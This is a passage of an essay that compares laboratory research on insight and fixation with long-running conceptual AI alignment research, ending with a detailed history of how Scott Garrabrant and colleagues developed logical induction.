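People do not seem to look for counterexamples naturally. In a well-known 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out by testing other sets of three. Many tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted the rule they had in mind, and most announced a wrong rule at first. The real rule was that the numbers go up, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted "even numbers". The experiment shows that people neglect a useful check, but it doesn't show that the check would solve a research problem. Failing to find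 a counterexample is also weak evidence that an idea is right if the searcher only tried familiar cases.

One person can propose a method and another can try to break it, as in the Alignment Research Center's work on getting an AI to report what it knows. The refusal to accept wrong answers in the Aha experiment supports dividing the work this way, since the person who had the idea may be the worst judge of it.

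At the Center, this exchange probably exposed flaws far sooner than experiments would have, although it hasn't produced a solution. A proposer and breaker with the same training may overlook the same assumption, so at least one breaker should come from outside the proposer's circle. If the breaker can invent any situation, however contrived, the exchange may rule out a method that would have worked well enough in practice.

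**Recorded predictions.** Researchers can write down how likely each step of a plan is to succeed before they start. This can be sobering even before any results arrive, because five independent steps that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 33% chance of all succeeding. A theorist can predict near-term outcomes, such as whether a particular colleague will find a serious flaw in an idea within two weeks, but can't usefully predict whether the idea would align a superhuman AI.

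The evidence for this is thin. Arnold's players recorded their predictions and saw them fail within the session, but they barely changed the next ones. Within a couple of hours, Arnold became good at a game that trains people to give accurate probabilities, but he found that the skill did not carry over well to questions he cared about. In a comment on his 2024 post, Arnold, who posts as Raemon, says he is betting that such predictions will prove useful but is not yet sure how best to make them.

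He also suggests having at least three plans, at least two of them based on different views of the problem, and working out what would make one switch from the favourite to another. This addresses the mistake in the exercise more directly than giving a probability does, because a player with three plans cannot easily claim that the level is solvable only if one particular assumption is true.

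## How do laboratory puzzles differ from research questions that take years?

Most experiments on impasse and insight use puzzles that a newcomer can understand at once. Such a puzzle has a solution and a fixed goal, takes minutes, and needs little special knowledge. One person works on it alone, is usually missing just one idea, and can tell when the answer is right. A conceptual alignment problem differs on all seven points, and each difference affects how far the laboratory findings apply to research.

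### There may be no solution

Unlike a researcher, a participant who has failed ten times at a laboratory puzzle can still be sure it has an answer, because psychologists choose puzzles that they know have one. The closest laboratory case to a research question that may have no answer is the checkerboard with two missing corners, which dominoes can't cover. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022) would like more people to try to prove that aligned AI is impossible or unlikely. The commenter imagines a mathematician who spends seven years trying to prove that something exists, then four hours proving that it can't exist.

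This difference weakens the laboratory findings, mainly because the size of their effects is a poor guide to how much the same methods would help with long-term research. In Kurtz's first experiment, writing down relations roughly doubled the success rate. If a researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem this year, doubling it gives 2%. Problems that have stayed open for years are also unusual, since researchers have already solved the ones that obvious ideas could solve.

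### Working out the goal is part of the work

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six conditions that people have proposed for calling a problem well structured. A matchstick sum meets nearly all of them. The last column applies his list to an alignment problem, which is an inference:

| Condition | A matchstick sum | Getting an AI to report what it knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
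| There is a definite test for a solution | The sum is true and only one stick has moved | People can test a method only where they already know the answer |
| The solver can describe the start, the goal and everything in between | All are arrangements of sticks | Nobody has settled which concepts to use |
| The solver can describe the possible moves | Moving a stick | Any definition, argument or training method might count |
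| The description has room for all the knowledge the solver may need | Arithmetic and the shapes of the symbols | Useful knowledge may come from any field |
| The description matches the outside world | Hardly matters | Nobody knows how well it fits future AI systems |
| All this takes a practicable amount of effort | Yes | Unknown |

Simon's example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The architect starts without a definite test of a good design and can't list every material and shape that might come up. Some relevant information appears only late, for example when a model shows how two parts of the building relate. Even the finished house may not turn out as planned, as with Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked.

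However, Simon thought there was no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Finding a proof in formal logic seems well structured because a computer can check each step, but it becomes ill structured once the solver may use an idea from outside the original description, such as an analogy with another proof. By this standard, an insight problem is ill structured for anyone who starts with the wrong representation, even though the experimenter's description of it is complete. Simon saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems need a new kind of thinking, which supports applying psychologists' findings on representational change to research.

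He also agreed that people spend much of their effort on structuring a problem and only a fraction on solving it. But he and Allen Newell rejected the stronger claim that structuring is the only real work. If it were, they argued, people would find only the first of several similar tasks difficult. That is close to what happened with the hardest matchstick sums, which became easy once students learned that an equation can have two equals signs. For some insight problems, then, finding the right description may be nearly all the work.

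In laboratory puzzle experiments, people only have to correct their own understanding of a problem that someone else has stated correctly. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) describes ill-structured tasks as also requiring people to find and revise goals and constraints. The experiments don't show whether techniques that help with puzzles also help with this.

### Knowledge can help or get in the way

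Most laboratory puzzles need only everyday knowledge, whereas alignment researchers know a great deal about their problems. Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, tested whether knowing a lot can cause fixation. Students saw three words one after another and looked for a fourth that goes with all of them. After "plate" and "broken", a baseball fan may think of "home", which works if the third word is "rest". If the third word is "shot", the answer is "glass". On misleading problems like the one with "shot", the 12 students who knew most about baseball solved 15% and the other 12 solved 40%. Each group solved half of the problems unrelated to baseball.

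In a second experiment, 40 people tried the problems twice, either straight through or with ten minutes of other tasks in between. The break helped people who knew little about baseball, while those who knew a lot improved more without one. Wiley suggests that experts' wrong ideas come back whenever they return to the problem, so it may be better to keep going until those ideas run out. If this is right, it weakens the case for incubation in research. But each combination of conditions had only about five people, and the knowledgeable people also did worse after a break on problems unrelated to baseball, which fixation on baseball can't explain. In one condition, they solved 56% of the unrelated problems they had first missed if they continued straight away, but only 21% after a break.

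Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, lists other cases in which novices did better than experts. In one, expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a new rule that disallowed some standard tax deductions. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, reply that many such studies test people outside the field they know, such as by giving baseball fans word puzzles.

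Bilalić and colleagues therefore tested chess players at chess. They showed them a position with two ways to win and asked for the shorter one. A well-known sequence called smothered mate took five moves, and a less familiar one took three. Players who missed the three-move win then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position:

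| Players | Found the three-move win with smothered mate possible | Found it with smothered mate impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| 6 International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 Masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 good club players (Class A) | Not tested | 63% |
| 8 fairly good club players (Class B) | Not tested | 13% |
| 8 average players (Class C) | Not tested | 0% |

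When the familiar win was available, Candidate Masters did no better than average players did when it wasn't. The effect also surprised other experts. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 of these experts both solutions, and the experts predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

Everyone noticed smothered mate first and then looked for something better. Those who failed typically gave up after eight or nine seconds, although they had unlimited time. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the successful players did not look for longer, so effort doesn't explain who succeeded. But when the three-move win was the only win available, International Masters took 23 seconds on average to find it and Candidate Masters took two minutes. Much of the harm from the familiar solution may have come from making players stop too soon. If so, a researcher with a method that works fairly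 well should spend longer than feels necessary looking for a different one.

The grandmasters' result suggests that enough expertise protects people from fixation, and a study of mathematics offers some support. Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical expertise*, compared 115 people who studied or worked in mathematics with 109 from subjects such as law and history. In some tasks, people learned a method on three problems and then got a fourth that needed a new one. The mathematics group switched methods more often, though they were no better than the others at thinking of uses for a tin can. This is weaker evidence than the chess experiment because the fixation came from a few minutes of practice rather than years of expertise.

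Knowledge may protect people from fixation only if it brings a rival idea to mind. In *Semantic Accessibility Is Associated with Reduced Experience-Induced Heuristic Fixation*, practicing one pattern of solution hurt people's performance on word puzzles only when the clues were weakly associated with the answer. A missing concept in alignment is probably an extreme case of weak association. Alignment also has no equivalent of a chess grandmaster, who has played thousands of games and seen how each one ended. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether an experienced alignment theorist is more like the grandmaster or the Candidate Master.

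### What happens over a longer time

Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, studied experts for longer than most insight experiments last. They filmed six PhD-level mathematicians, who each worked alone for about an hour at a board in their own department, trying to prove two statements from the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in which the median score is usually zero or one out of 120.

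One person, who did not know what the researchers expected to find, noted every time a mathematician's attention moved between things on the board, such as from an equation to a sketch. Another noted each time a mathematician announced an insight, for example with "Oh I see!", which happened 24 times in just over four hours. The researchers then calculated how unexpected each shift of attention was, given that person's behaviour over the previous minute:

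surprisal = −log₂(probability of the shift)

A shift of attention that a mathematician has made half the time has a surprisal of 1, and one she has made an eighth of the time has a surprisal of 3. In one session, a mathematician kept looking from a line she had drawn to a list of numbers next to it. About 30 seconds before an insight, she looked from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board, which she had rarely done.

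The average surprisal was 1.23 shortly before an insight and 1.07 when no insight was near. It began to rise more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke. When Tabatabaeian and colleagues shuffled the order of the shifts within each session, they rarely got such a large rise by chance. But the rise is small. It corresponds to a typical shift becoming about 43% likely instead of 48%, a difference an observer in the room would hardly notice.

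Like the eye movements in the matchstick experiments, this suggests people change how they look at a problem before they notice a new idea, but it doesn't show that jumping around the board on purpose would help. Tabatabaeian and colleagues mention that mathematicians may become frustrated and less attached to an old idea, decide to look for new connections, or find one by accident because two things are on the same board. The researchers also counted an insight whenever somebody announced one, whether or not it led to a proof.

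They illustrate the process with a simple model in which understanding, U, runs from 0 (complete misconception) to 1:

rate of change of U = γI − F

I is the pull towards a better idea, F is the pull back to the old one, and γ sets how strong the first pull is. Small random disturbances also push understanding, U, up and down. As γ slowly increases, U stays low for a long time and then jumps. If research works like this, a year without visible progress need not mean that nothing is changing. But the model assumes that γ increases, and a solver whose γ never increased would also show no visible progress during that year.

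Sudden understanding is also common when people learn mathematics that others have discovered. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people the concept of a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface. Thirty-four of them reported a Eureka experience, and these experiences were associated with better learning. So aha experiences also occur outside trick puzzles, but an hour-long lesson is very different from five years on a research question. The evidence on longer periods is mostly diaries and memories, which don't settle whether the same processes matter.

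### One solver or a whole field

The molecular biologists Dunbar recorded discussed their work every week, whereas most participants in insight experiments work alone. A field can also get past one person's fixation when someone else takes up the problem. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought the people who make fundamental discoveries are almost always very young or new to the field. Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

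Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's remark in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, typically at about 61, and compared each scientist's research areas with similar areas whose leading scientist lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area and other people published more. An earlier version of the paper puts the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited and drew on different earlier work.

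The researchers were surprised to find that the new papers came mostly from people who had been working in other fields, not from the dead scientist's rivals. While the stars were alive, outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge them, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. After a star's death, though, fewer outsiders came in where the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication. There are signs that the same was true where researchers were closely connected or shared a narrow set of ideas.

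This is good evidence that a leading scientist can discourage useful work by outsiders without meaning to. It is weaker evidence that newcomers are better at solving stuck problems, because nobody established that the areas were stuck, and a highly cited paper need not solve anything. The outsiders also chose when and where to enter, so they may have picked areas where their knowledge was especially useful. Being new to a field is also different from being new to research, and Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations probably resembles pure mathematics more than medicine.

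The laboratory findings on fixation matter more for a field in which everyone learned the problem from the same few papers than for one whose members make different assumptions and are willing to disagree in public. In the first kind of field, a single wrong assumption can hold up everyone.

### Recognising an important idea

A puzzle solver can usually check an answer in seconds, but a researcher may have to judge an idea years before anyone can test it. Ngo, who works on AI safety, proposes a partial substitute for testing. He thinks people who have made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the main insight in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners need not agree that it solves the problem, but they should easily see that it would be a big insight if true. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration meets this standard. Ngo also cites the computer scientist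 Scott Aaronson, who distrusts any claimed solution to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computing, if the paper gives no clear overview of how it gets past the barriers that stopped earlier attempts.

Ngo then applies the test to the main ideas behind several alignment proposals. One is that people can supervise an AI's work on a complex task by breaking the task into parts. He objects that people do this whenever they evaluate anything. The insight would therefore have to be about how to break up the task, and he sees little progress on that. Another idea, from Stuart Russell, is that an AI uncertain about what people want will let them correct it. Ngo doesn't believe this, but he praises Russell for stating the idea clearly enough to make the disagreement obvious. He thinks none of the proposals is powerful enough for the hardest version of the problem.

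Ngo is especially strict because he thinks the training that makes an AI more generally capable also tends to make it misaligned. If he is right, someone who keeps adjusting a proposal without a powerful new idea is more likely to lose sight of its flaw than to find a real exception. He therefore asks people to say which part of their proposal addresses the hard part of the problem, or to admit that it would work only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

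One idea on Ngo's list was that weight-sharing, in which a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers in several places, makes deception much harder. Ngo called this the main argument that made him optimistic about getting an AI to report what it knows. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked in the comments for an explanation or a reference. Johannes Treutlein was curious too, and wondered whether weight-sharing might instead make deception more likely by favouring simple solutions. Nobody answered them. Schulman's question shows how Ngo's test can be useful, because stating the idea in one sentence made it easy to ask for the missing argument.

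Ngo acknowledges that the test has exceptions. Alan Turing's abstract computing machine could easily have looked like a complicated mess until he proved something with it, and physicists first saw quantisation, the basis of quantum mechanics, as a trick to make their equations work. An explanation can also be compelling and wrong, and people are poor judges of their own sudden ideas. So the test replaces only a little of the feedback that puzzle solvers get, and the missing feedback clearly weakens any finding that relies on people recognising the right answer when it is applied to research.

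### One missing step or many

In a typical insight problem, a solver who gets the right idea is almost finished. The nine-dot puzzle is harder because the solver still has work to do after getting the right idea. A research question may need dozens of ideas, several of which look wrong at first.

A commenter called adamShimi raises this objection to Ngo's test. He expects that almost every great scientific insight depended on an earlier idea that would have failed the test, and he suspects Ngo of judging Darwin and Einstein by their finished theories. Some insights also change what a theory has to explain. On one reading, Galileo had to redefine motion and rest before a moving Earth made sense, and his contemporaries could have seen this as changing the rules. Someone who dropped every idea that failed Ngo's test might therefore drop the mistakes that lead to a breakthrough.

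Ngo liked this objection. He replied that Darwin's main insight still needed decades of work, so he was not judging only finished theories. He also said he would be happy if people just distinguished "I have an insight that might solve the problem" from "this is the best direction I have". With that distinction, the test seems reasonable for deciding how much to trust a proposal, but much too strict for deciding what to explore.

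Eric Drexler, who has proposed thinking about advanced AI as a collection of services, doubts that alignment needs one big insight. He considers it an engineering task, like spaceflight or computer chip development. Engineers solved those problems by improving and combining many parts, and he thinks it would be a mistake to ask which part solved the hard problem. Ngo had already allowed for this possibility, so the two disagree mainly about how likely it is. If Drexler is right, research on insight applies to small obstacles along the way but has little bearing on alignment as a whole.

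Even if Ngo is right, several ideas may be missing at once, so the laboratory findings are a weaker guide to how soon a technique should produce results.

### Does practice on puzzles improve research?

Raymond Arnold, whose planning exercise produced the nine failed predictions, spent about a year trying to get better at answering confusing questions. He most wanted to get better at thinking of ways to make progress when a situation looks hopeless. He practised on physics questions, difficult multiple-choice science questions, puzzle and strategy games, and a reflex game that he beat in 40 hours after failing to beat it for eight years. Then he tried to use what he had learned in his ordinary work.

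In the list that he published as Raemon, seven skills seemed the most general:

- Taking breaks or naps, because five hours a day of hard physics questions left him exhausted.
- Using paper, large screens or spreadsheets when a problem doesn't fit in his head. He once drew successive moments on semi-transparent sheets so that he could see how objects moved.
- Staying with a confusing problem when he feels an urge to pick an answer and move on.
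- Noticing the difference between having run out of doubts and understanding the answer so well that any other would surprise him.
- Working backwards from what success would look like, to avoid spending time on whatever is easiest to try.
- Asking what his goal is.
- Having several plans.

Arnold thinks these skills help in his own work, but he has no comparison with what he would have achieved without the practice. A commenter who used similar habits in alignment research thought they were making faster progress but had no clear results yet.

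In *Exercise*, Arnold gives full instructions for his two-to-three-hour planning exercise with the game Baba Is You. Players write a plan before they touch anything, list possible surprises, and revise the plan if a surprise seems more likely than what they had predicted. After three serious attempts they may play normally, and at the end they spend ten minutes on what they could have done better. Arnold had tried the exercise on about six people, including himself, and wrote that he didn't know whether it would transfer to the areas he cares about.

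An obvious objection to the exercise is that researchers would always experiment first. Arnold agrees that this is usually better, since a few minutes of experimenting can show that hours of thought went in the wrong direction. He designed the exercise for problems where experiments are slow or unclear, or where the first attempt has to succeed. He also worries that newcomers to alignment avoid theory because other kinds of research give them quicker feedback.

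The complaint is still partly right. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on Ngo's essay, thinks that people without a clear theory should gather data if they can. John Wentworth advised Arnold to start trying things while the hard parts are unclear, and to hold off on solutions once they are clear. Baba Is You players know very little about the hard parts of their first level, so by Wentworth's rule they should be moving things around. Theorists can also experiment in a sense, by working through a small example or looking for a counterexample. The exercise forbids the equivalent, so it may train people for a situation that is rarer than it seems.

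People who practise one kind of matchstick sum get much better at that kind, and Ahmed's training on riddles helped with similar riddles but not with others. In *Investigating the effect of mental set on insight problem solving* (2008), practice on insight problems made some later problems easier and others harder, depending on which kind people had practised. Chrysikou's training in unusual categories did help with a mixed set of puzzles, so broader transfer seems possible. But she tested participants on short puzzles with known answers, and transfer to those is a much smaller step than transfer from a video game to alignment theory.

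Mathematics has a similar gap between competition problems and research. Computational Complexity's *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025) argues that finding and proving new theorems takes different skills from competitions. AI models have since shown that the same system can be good at both. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians were soon using them to prove new results, sometimes doing in a day what once took weeks or months. That doesn't show that practising competition problems made the models good at research, since developers trained them on a great deal else, and it is even weaker evidence about whether a person would benefit from a few hours of puzzles.

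A proper test would randomly assign researchers to puzzle practice or to the same number of extra hours on their own problems. Breakthroughs would take too long to arrive, so judges who don't know who practised could instead count the serious flaws each person finds in a set of new alignment proposals. That would measure only one part of research, but it is closer to the real work than solving more levels of Baba Is You.

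## How was one stuck problem in alignment theory solved?

In February 2016 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the main idea for solving a conceptual alignment problem he had worked on for more than two years. His *History of the Development of Logical Induction* lists the steps month by month, so we can compare a real success with psychologists' laboratory findings.

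### Probabilities for facts that are already fixed

The problem was how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. The first is 3 to the power of 3, or 27. The second is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it. Nobody is ever likely to find out the third number's first digit, so the reasoner has to judge how probable it is that the digit is a 1.

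A sensible answer is 30%, even though the digit is already fixed and not random. Every number in the series is a power of 3, and in the long run 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1 (six of the first twenty do). Someone with no quick way to work out the digit can hardly do better than this estimate.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this answer. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. In formal logic, any statement implies a true one, so if the digit is a 1, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. So the theory only describes reasoners who already know every consequence of what they believe.

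This matters for alignment because an AI often has to predict what a program, possibly another AI or itself, will do before it can work out the answer. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will too. It may be unable to prove whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate, and then it would need a probability that it will.

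In 2013 researchers could not say exactly what a solution would look like. They usually listed properties that a good reasoner should have and studied how these fitted together, according to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper collects 17 such properties from the literature, and no algorithm can have all of them.

### From the first proposal to two algorithms

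Garrabrant's first proposal was to keep correcting probabilities that didn't add up. If a statement had 70% and its negation 50%, for example, the method would shift both until they totalled 100%, then move on to the next inconsistency. He guessed that the probabilities would eventually converge, but did not prove it. In December 2013 he described the method to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and had a better proposal.

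They studied Garrabrant's idea together until they noticed that learning "A implies B" could make B much less likely. That is absurd, because learning this rules out only cases where A is true and B is false, so they gave up the idea.

Other researchers had found an easier question. They commonly assumed that the reasoner already knows everything provable and asked only about statements that nobody can prove or refute, as Garrabrant describes in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). This change of representation leaves out the first-digit problem, since anyone with enough time could calculate the digit.

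In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed giving a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a narrower goal called the Benford test, after Benford's law, which gives the frequencies of first digits. An algorithm has a limited time to evaluate each statement. It passes if the probability it gives to the nth number in a particular series beginning with a 1 approaches 30.1% as n increases. Since a programmer could build in that number, the general version of the test covers every series of statements whose truth looks like a run of coin flips to any program with similar time limits.

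For six months, Garrabrant and a small group in Los Angeles found nothing that passed. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes one failed attempt, based on a well-known prediction method that combines all possible computer programs and favours short ones. Garrabrant published it because he found its failure surprising and informative.

In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, which he calls "really hacky and ugly". It goes through short programs that sort statements into classes, counts how many of the settled statements in each class are true, and picks the probability that these counts contradict least.

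While turning this into a paper, Garrabrant noticed that the algorithm might never settle on a probability for some individual statements. Demski's method did settle, and its final probabilities were consistent with one another, but its earlier guesses weren't guaranteed to be sensible. Garrabrant adjusted his framework to cover both methods and set out to find one algorithm that would make sensible early guesses and also settle on consistent probabilities. He hoped such an algorithm would have to be less ugly. The Benford test paper ends with the question of whether one exists.

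He then worked toward this goal from both sides. In July 2015 he defined a stricter form of Demski's kind of consistency, without knowing how to achieve it. A couple of months later his colleague Benya Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method achieved it. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) presents the result. In November 2015 Garrabrant found a cleaner algorithm that passed the Benford test. In this algorithm, a group of hypotheses make predictions, and each may skip any day. In December he devised a harder version of the test, which this algorithm failed. In January 2016 he found a way to pass the harder test too, using a lemma (a minor theorem that helps to prove others) that Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, had proved for a different project.

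### The idea on the walk to work

The decisive idea came in February 2016, while Garrabrant was walking to work. Suppose that a reasoner has to buy and sell bets at its own probabilities. A bet on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means a price of 30 cents. Garrabrant realised that a reasoner who lacked either of the two virtues would lose money to some gambler again and again:

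| What is wrong with the probabilities | How a gambler profits |
| --- | --- |
| The reasoner keeps giving 20% to statements of a kind that is true 30% of the time | Buys each bet for 20 cents and gains 10 cents on average |
| The probability of a statement never settles, and keeps moving between 40% and 60% | Buys at 40 cents, sells at 60 and repeats |
| A statement and its negation total only 90% | Buys both bets for 90 cents, one of which must be worth $1 |

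The first gambler wins money when the probabilities fail the Benford test, and the other two win when the probabilities do not settle or are inconsistent. Garrabrant could therefore replace his two goals with the single goal that no gambler who starts with limited money, sees the probabilities every day and bets whenever it likes should be able to win without limit.

He told his colleagues, and Taylor pointed out that they could require gamblers to change their bets gradually as prices change. This deals with the paradox in the statement "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." At any price below 50 cents, the statement is true and worth $1, so a gambler should buy. At any higher price, it is false and worthless, so the gambler should sell. Gamblers who can switch abruptly from buying to selling profit at every price. If they have to change gradually, there must be a price in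 between at which they do neither.

On the same day, Garrabrant and Taylor showed that there are prices no such gambler can exploit, and that such prices guarantee both virtues. The team spent another six months tidying up the theory, but their first algorithm already had nearly all the properties in the final paper.

Oscar Cunningham outlines the algorithm in a comment on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). It combines all the permitted gamblers into one, then chooses prices each day at which this combined gambler makes no bets and so never wins. The team constructed the combined gambler to win without limit if any of its members could, so no member can win without limit.

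### The criterion

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues call the gamblers traders. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for every statement, while a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. The reasoner satisfies their criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits these prices.

"Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to compute the trader's strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On each day, the trader's bets have a range of possible values, given what has been proved by then. In the paper, the trader "exploits" the prices if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

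For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one bet on it every day, and the proof arrives on day 10. Before then, the trader can lose at most $4.50, the price of nine bets. From day 10 every bet is worth $1, so the trader's total gain is $5 by that day and $500 by day 1,000. Because the gain keeps growing without limit while the possible loss is limited, the trader exploits the prices. Someone who doubles the stake after every loss may also win without limit, but has to risk unlimited amounts, so that strategy doesn't count as exploitation under the criterion.

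This is a weaker version of a classical rule. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti justified the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, known as a Dutch book. But the rule also condemns a sensible reasoner who says 30% about the unknown first digit. Someone who had somehow calculated the digit could buy or sell that bet for 30 cents and be certain to win. Yuan explains that the new criterion asks for much less:

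| | Classical rule | Logical induction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which gamblers matter | All, including those who know every mathematical truth | Those whose strategy a computer can work out efficiently |
| What they must not be able to do | Make the reasoner certain to lose | Win without limit while risking a limited amount |

The team designed its algorithm to have just two of the 17 properties, being computable and hard to exploit in this sense. Ten others turned out to follow from these. One is that a logical inductor learns patterns long before it receives the proofs. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes far longer than the last. A logical inductor learns to assign a high probability to the next output being 0, 1 or 2 long before the run finishes. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced bets on this and profit when they paid out. Garrabrant and colleagues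 compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

The fact that so much follows from one rule is good evidence that the rule captures something important about reasoning. However, most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can calculate in advance how long that is. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

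### How well the laboratory findings fit

Before the problem was solved, experts already knew it was too strict to require that no set of bets guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, both called for a weaker requirement, and that Hacking's own attempt was unsatisfactory. The solution drops the strict requirement, so it looks like constraint relaxation, but for almost fifty years the difficulty was finding a replacement. Nine-dot solvers have a similar difficulty, because they still have to find the right lines after they draw outside the square. Part of the answer came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that any solution would have to account for limits on computing time.

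The idea Garrabrant had on the walk fits re-encoding better. He described his two goals in new terms, as protection against gamblers, and saw that they were the same goal. People who solved the checkerboard puzzle had noticed what their failed attempts had in common, while Garrabrant compared two methods that each partly worked. He could do this only because he and Demski had spent years producing those methods.

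The betting argument is an example of analogical transfer, though from a closely related subject, because people had used such arguments to justify probability theory itself. A reader of Garrabrant's history found this step the most surprising and asked how much the classical theorems had suggested it. Someone replied that they were somewhere between "very" and "crucially" important, but worded this as a prediction rather than a memory. The 2016 paper calls these arguments a key inspiration, but that doesn't show that Garrabrant was thinking of them on his walk. Taylor's suggestion is a clearer case of transfer, because researchers already used gradual change to avoid similar paradoxes in work on reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

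The walk provides little evidence about incubation. Garrabrant doesn't mention setting the problem aside beforehand. In January he had solved a closely related problem and started writing a paper about it, and he may well have been thinking about the subject deliberately as he walked.

There was no obvious impasse just before the idea either. The six months of failure come closest to one, but they ended in an ugly algorithm rather than an insight, and by the end of 2015 Garrabrant was making steady progress.

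Much of that progress came from making the problem harder. He required two virtues instead of one, added a stricter form of consistency, and then set a more difficult Benford test. Adding requirements may have helped because few methods can meet several at once, even if makeshift methods can meet one. The experiments on insight can't show whether adding requirements works, because the solvers had no reason to do it.

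Adding requirements can also make a problem impossible. No algorithm can combine two of the other properties on the list with the reasonable-sounding requirement that it become certain of a true general law as it sees more and more examples. *Benford Test with Gaps* proposes a version of the test that includes undecidable statements, and proves that a similar but stronger version is impossible to pass. A researcher who adds a requirement should also look for a proof that it can't be met.

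Partial solutions also mattered, unlike in a matchstick sum, which is either right or wrong. The ugly algorithm showed that one of the two goals was achievable and gave Garrabrant something to improve. He also depended on other people far more than participants in most insight experiments do. Demski supplied the second method, Fallenstein achieved the stricter consistency, and Taylor provided the lemma and the requirement of gradual change. The lemma helped finish the algorithm that came just before the February idea, though the history doesn't show that the idea itself needed the lemma.

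### What one success can show

Garrabrant wrote his history after the fact, because people kept asking him how the discovery had happened. He admits that he can't remember exactly when he had each part of the first proposal. Anyone who knows the solution is also likely to remember the steps that led to it better than the steps that didn't. Except for the account of the walk, which rests on memory alone, a good part of the story is supported by publications from the time. The failed attempt based on simple programs appeared in June 2015, and the paper that described the goal of achieving both virtues at once came out that autumn, months before anyone knew the answer.

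The history shows that researchers can solve a conceptual problem without first agreeing on what would count as a solution. It can't show which steps were necessary or how often the same approach fails. The shutdown problem is a useful comparison because it remains unsolved, even though Nate Soares co-wrote both the 2015 paper on it and *Logical Induction*. Luck also played a part, as Garrabrant says, since he met Demski by chance.

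Logical uncertainty may also have been unusually well suited to this approach. A proof can settle whether an algorithm passes the Benford test, so Garrabrant and Taylor could check the idea on the day he had it. There is no comparable test for a new idea about how an AI acquires its goals.

### What the result has contributed since

The 2016 paper and a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), both call logical induction a partial solution. Nobody can direct the algorithm to concentrate on one question that matters for a decision. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. An AI that chooses between actions may need such answers, because it has to consider what would happen if it took an action that its program will never take. The theory also doesn't explain how people come up with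 new ideas, since the algorithm works through every efficient strategy.

So far, logical induction has mainly been used in further theory. In 2026 Levine presented it to mathematicians as one precise answer to how an AI with limited computing power could predict another program before any proof is available. *Seeking Collaborators* also reports a limited result on "tiling" for a decision theory based on logical induction. Researchers who work on tiling study when an agent would approve of successors that reason the way it does, which matters if AI systems will design other AI systems.

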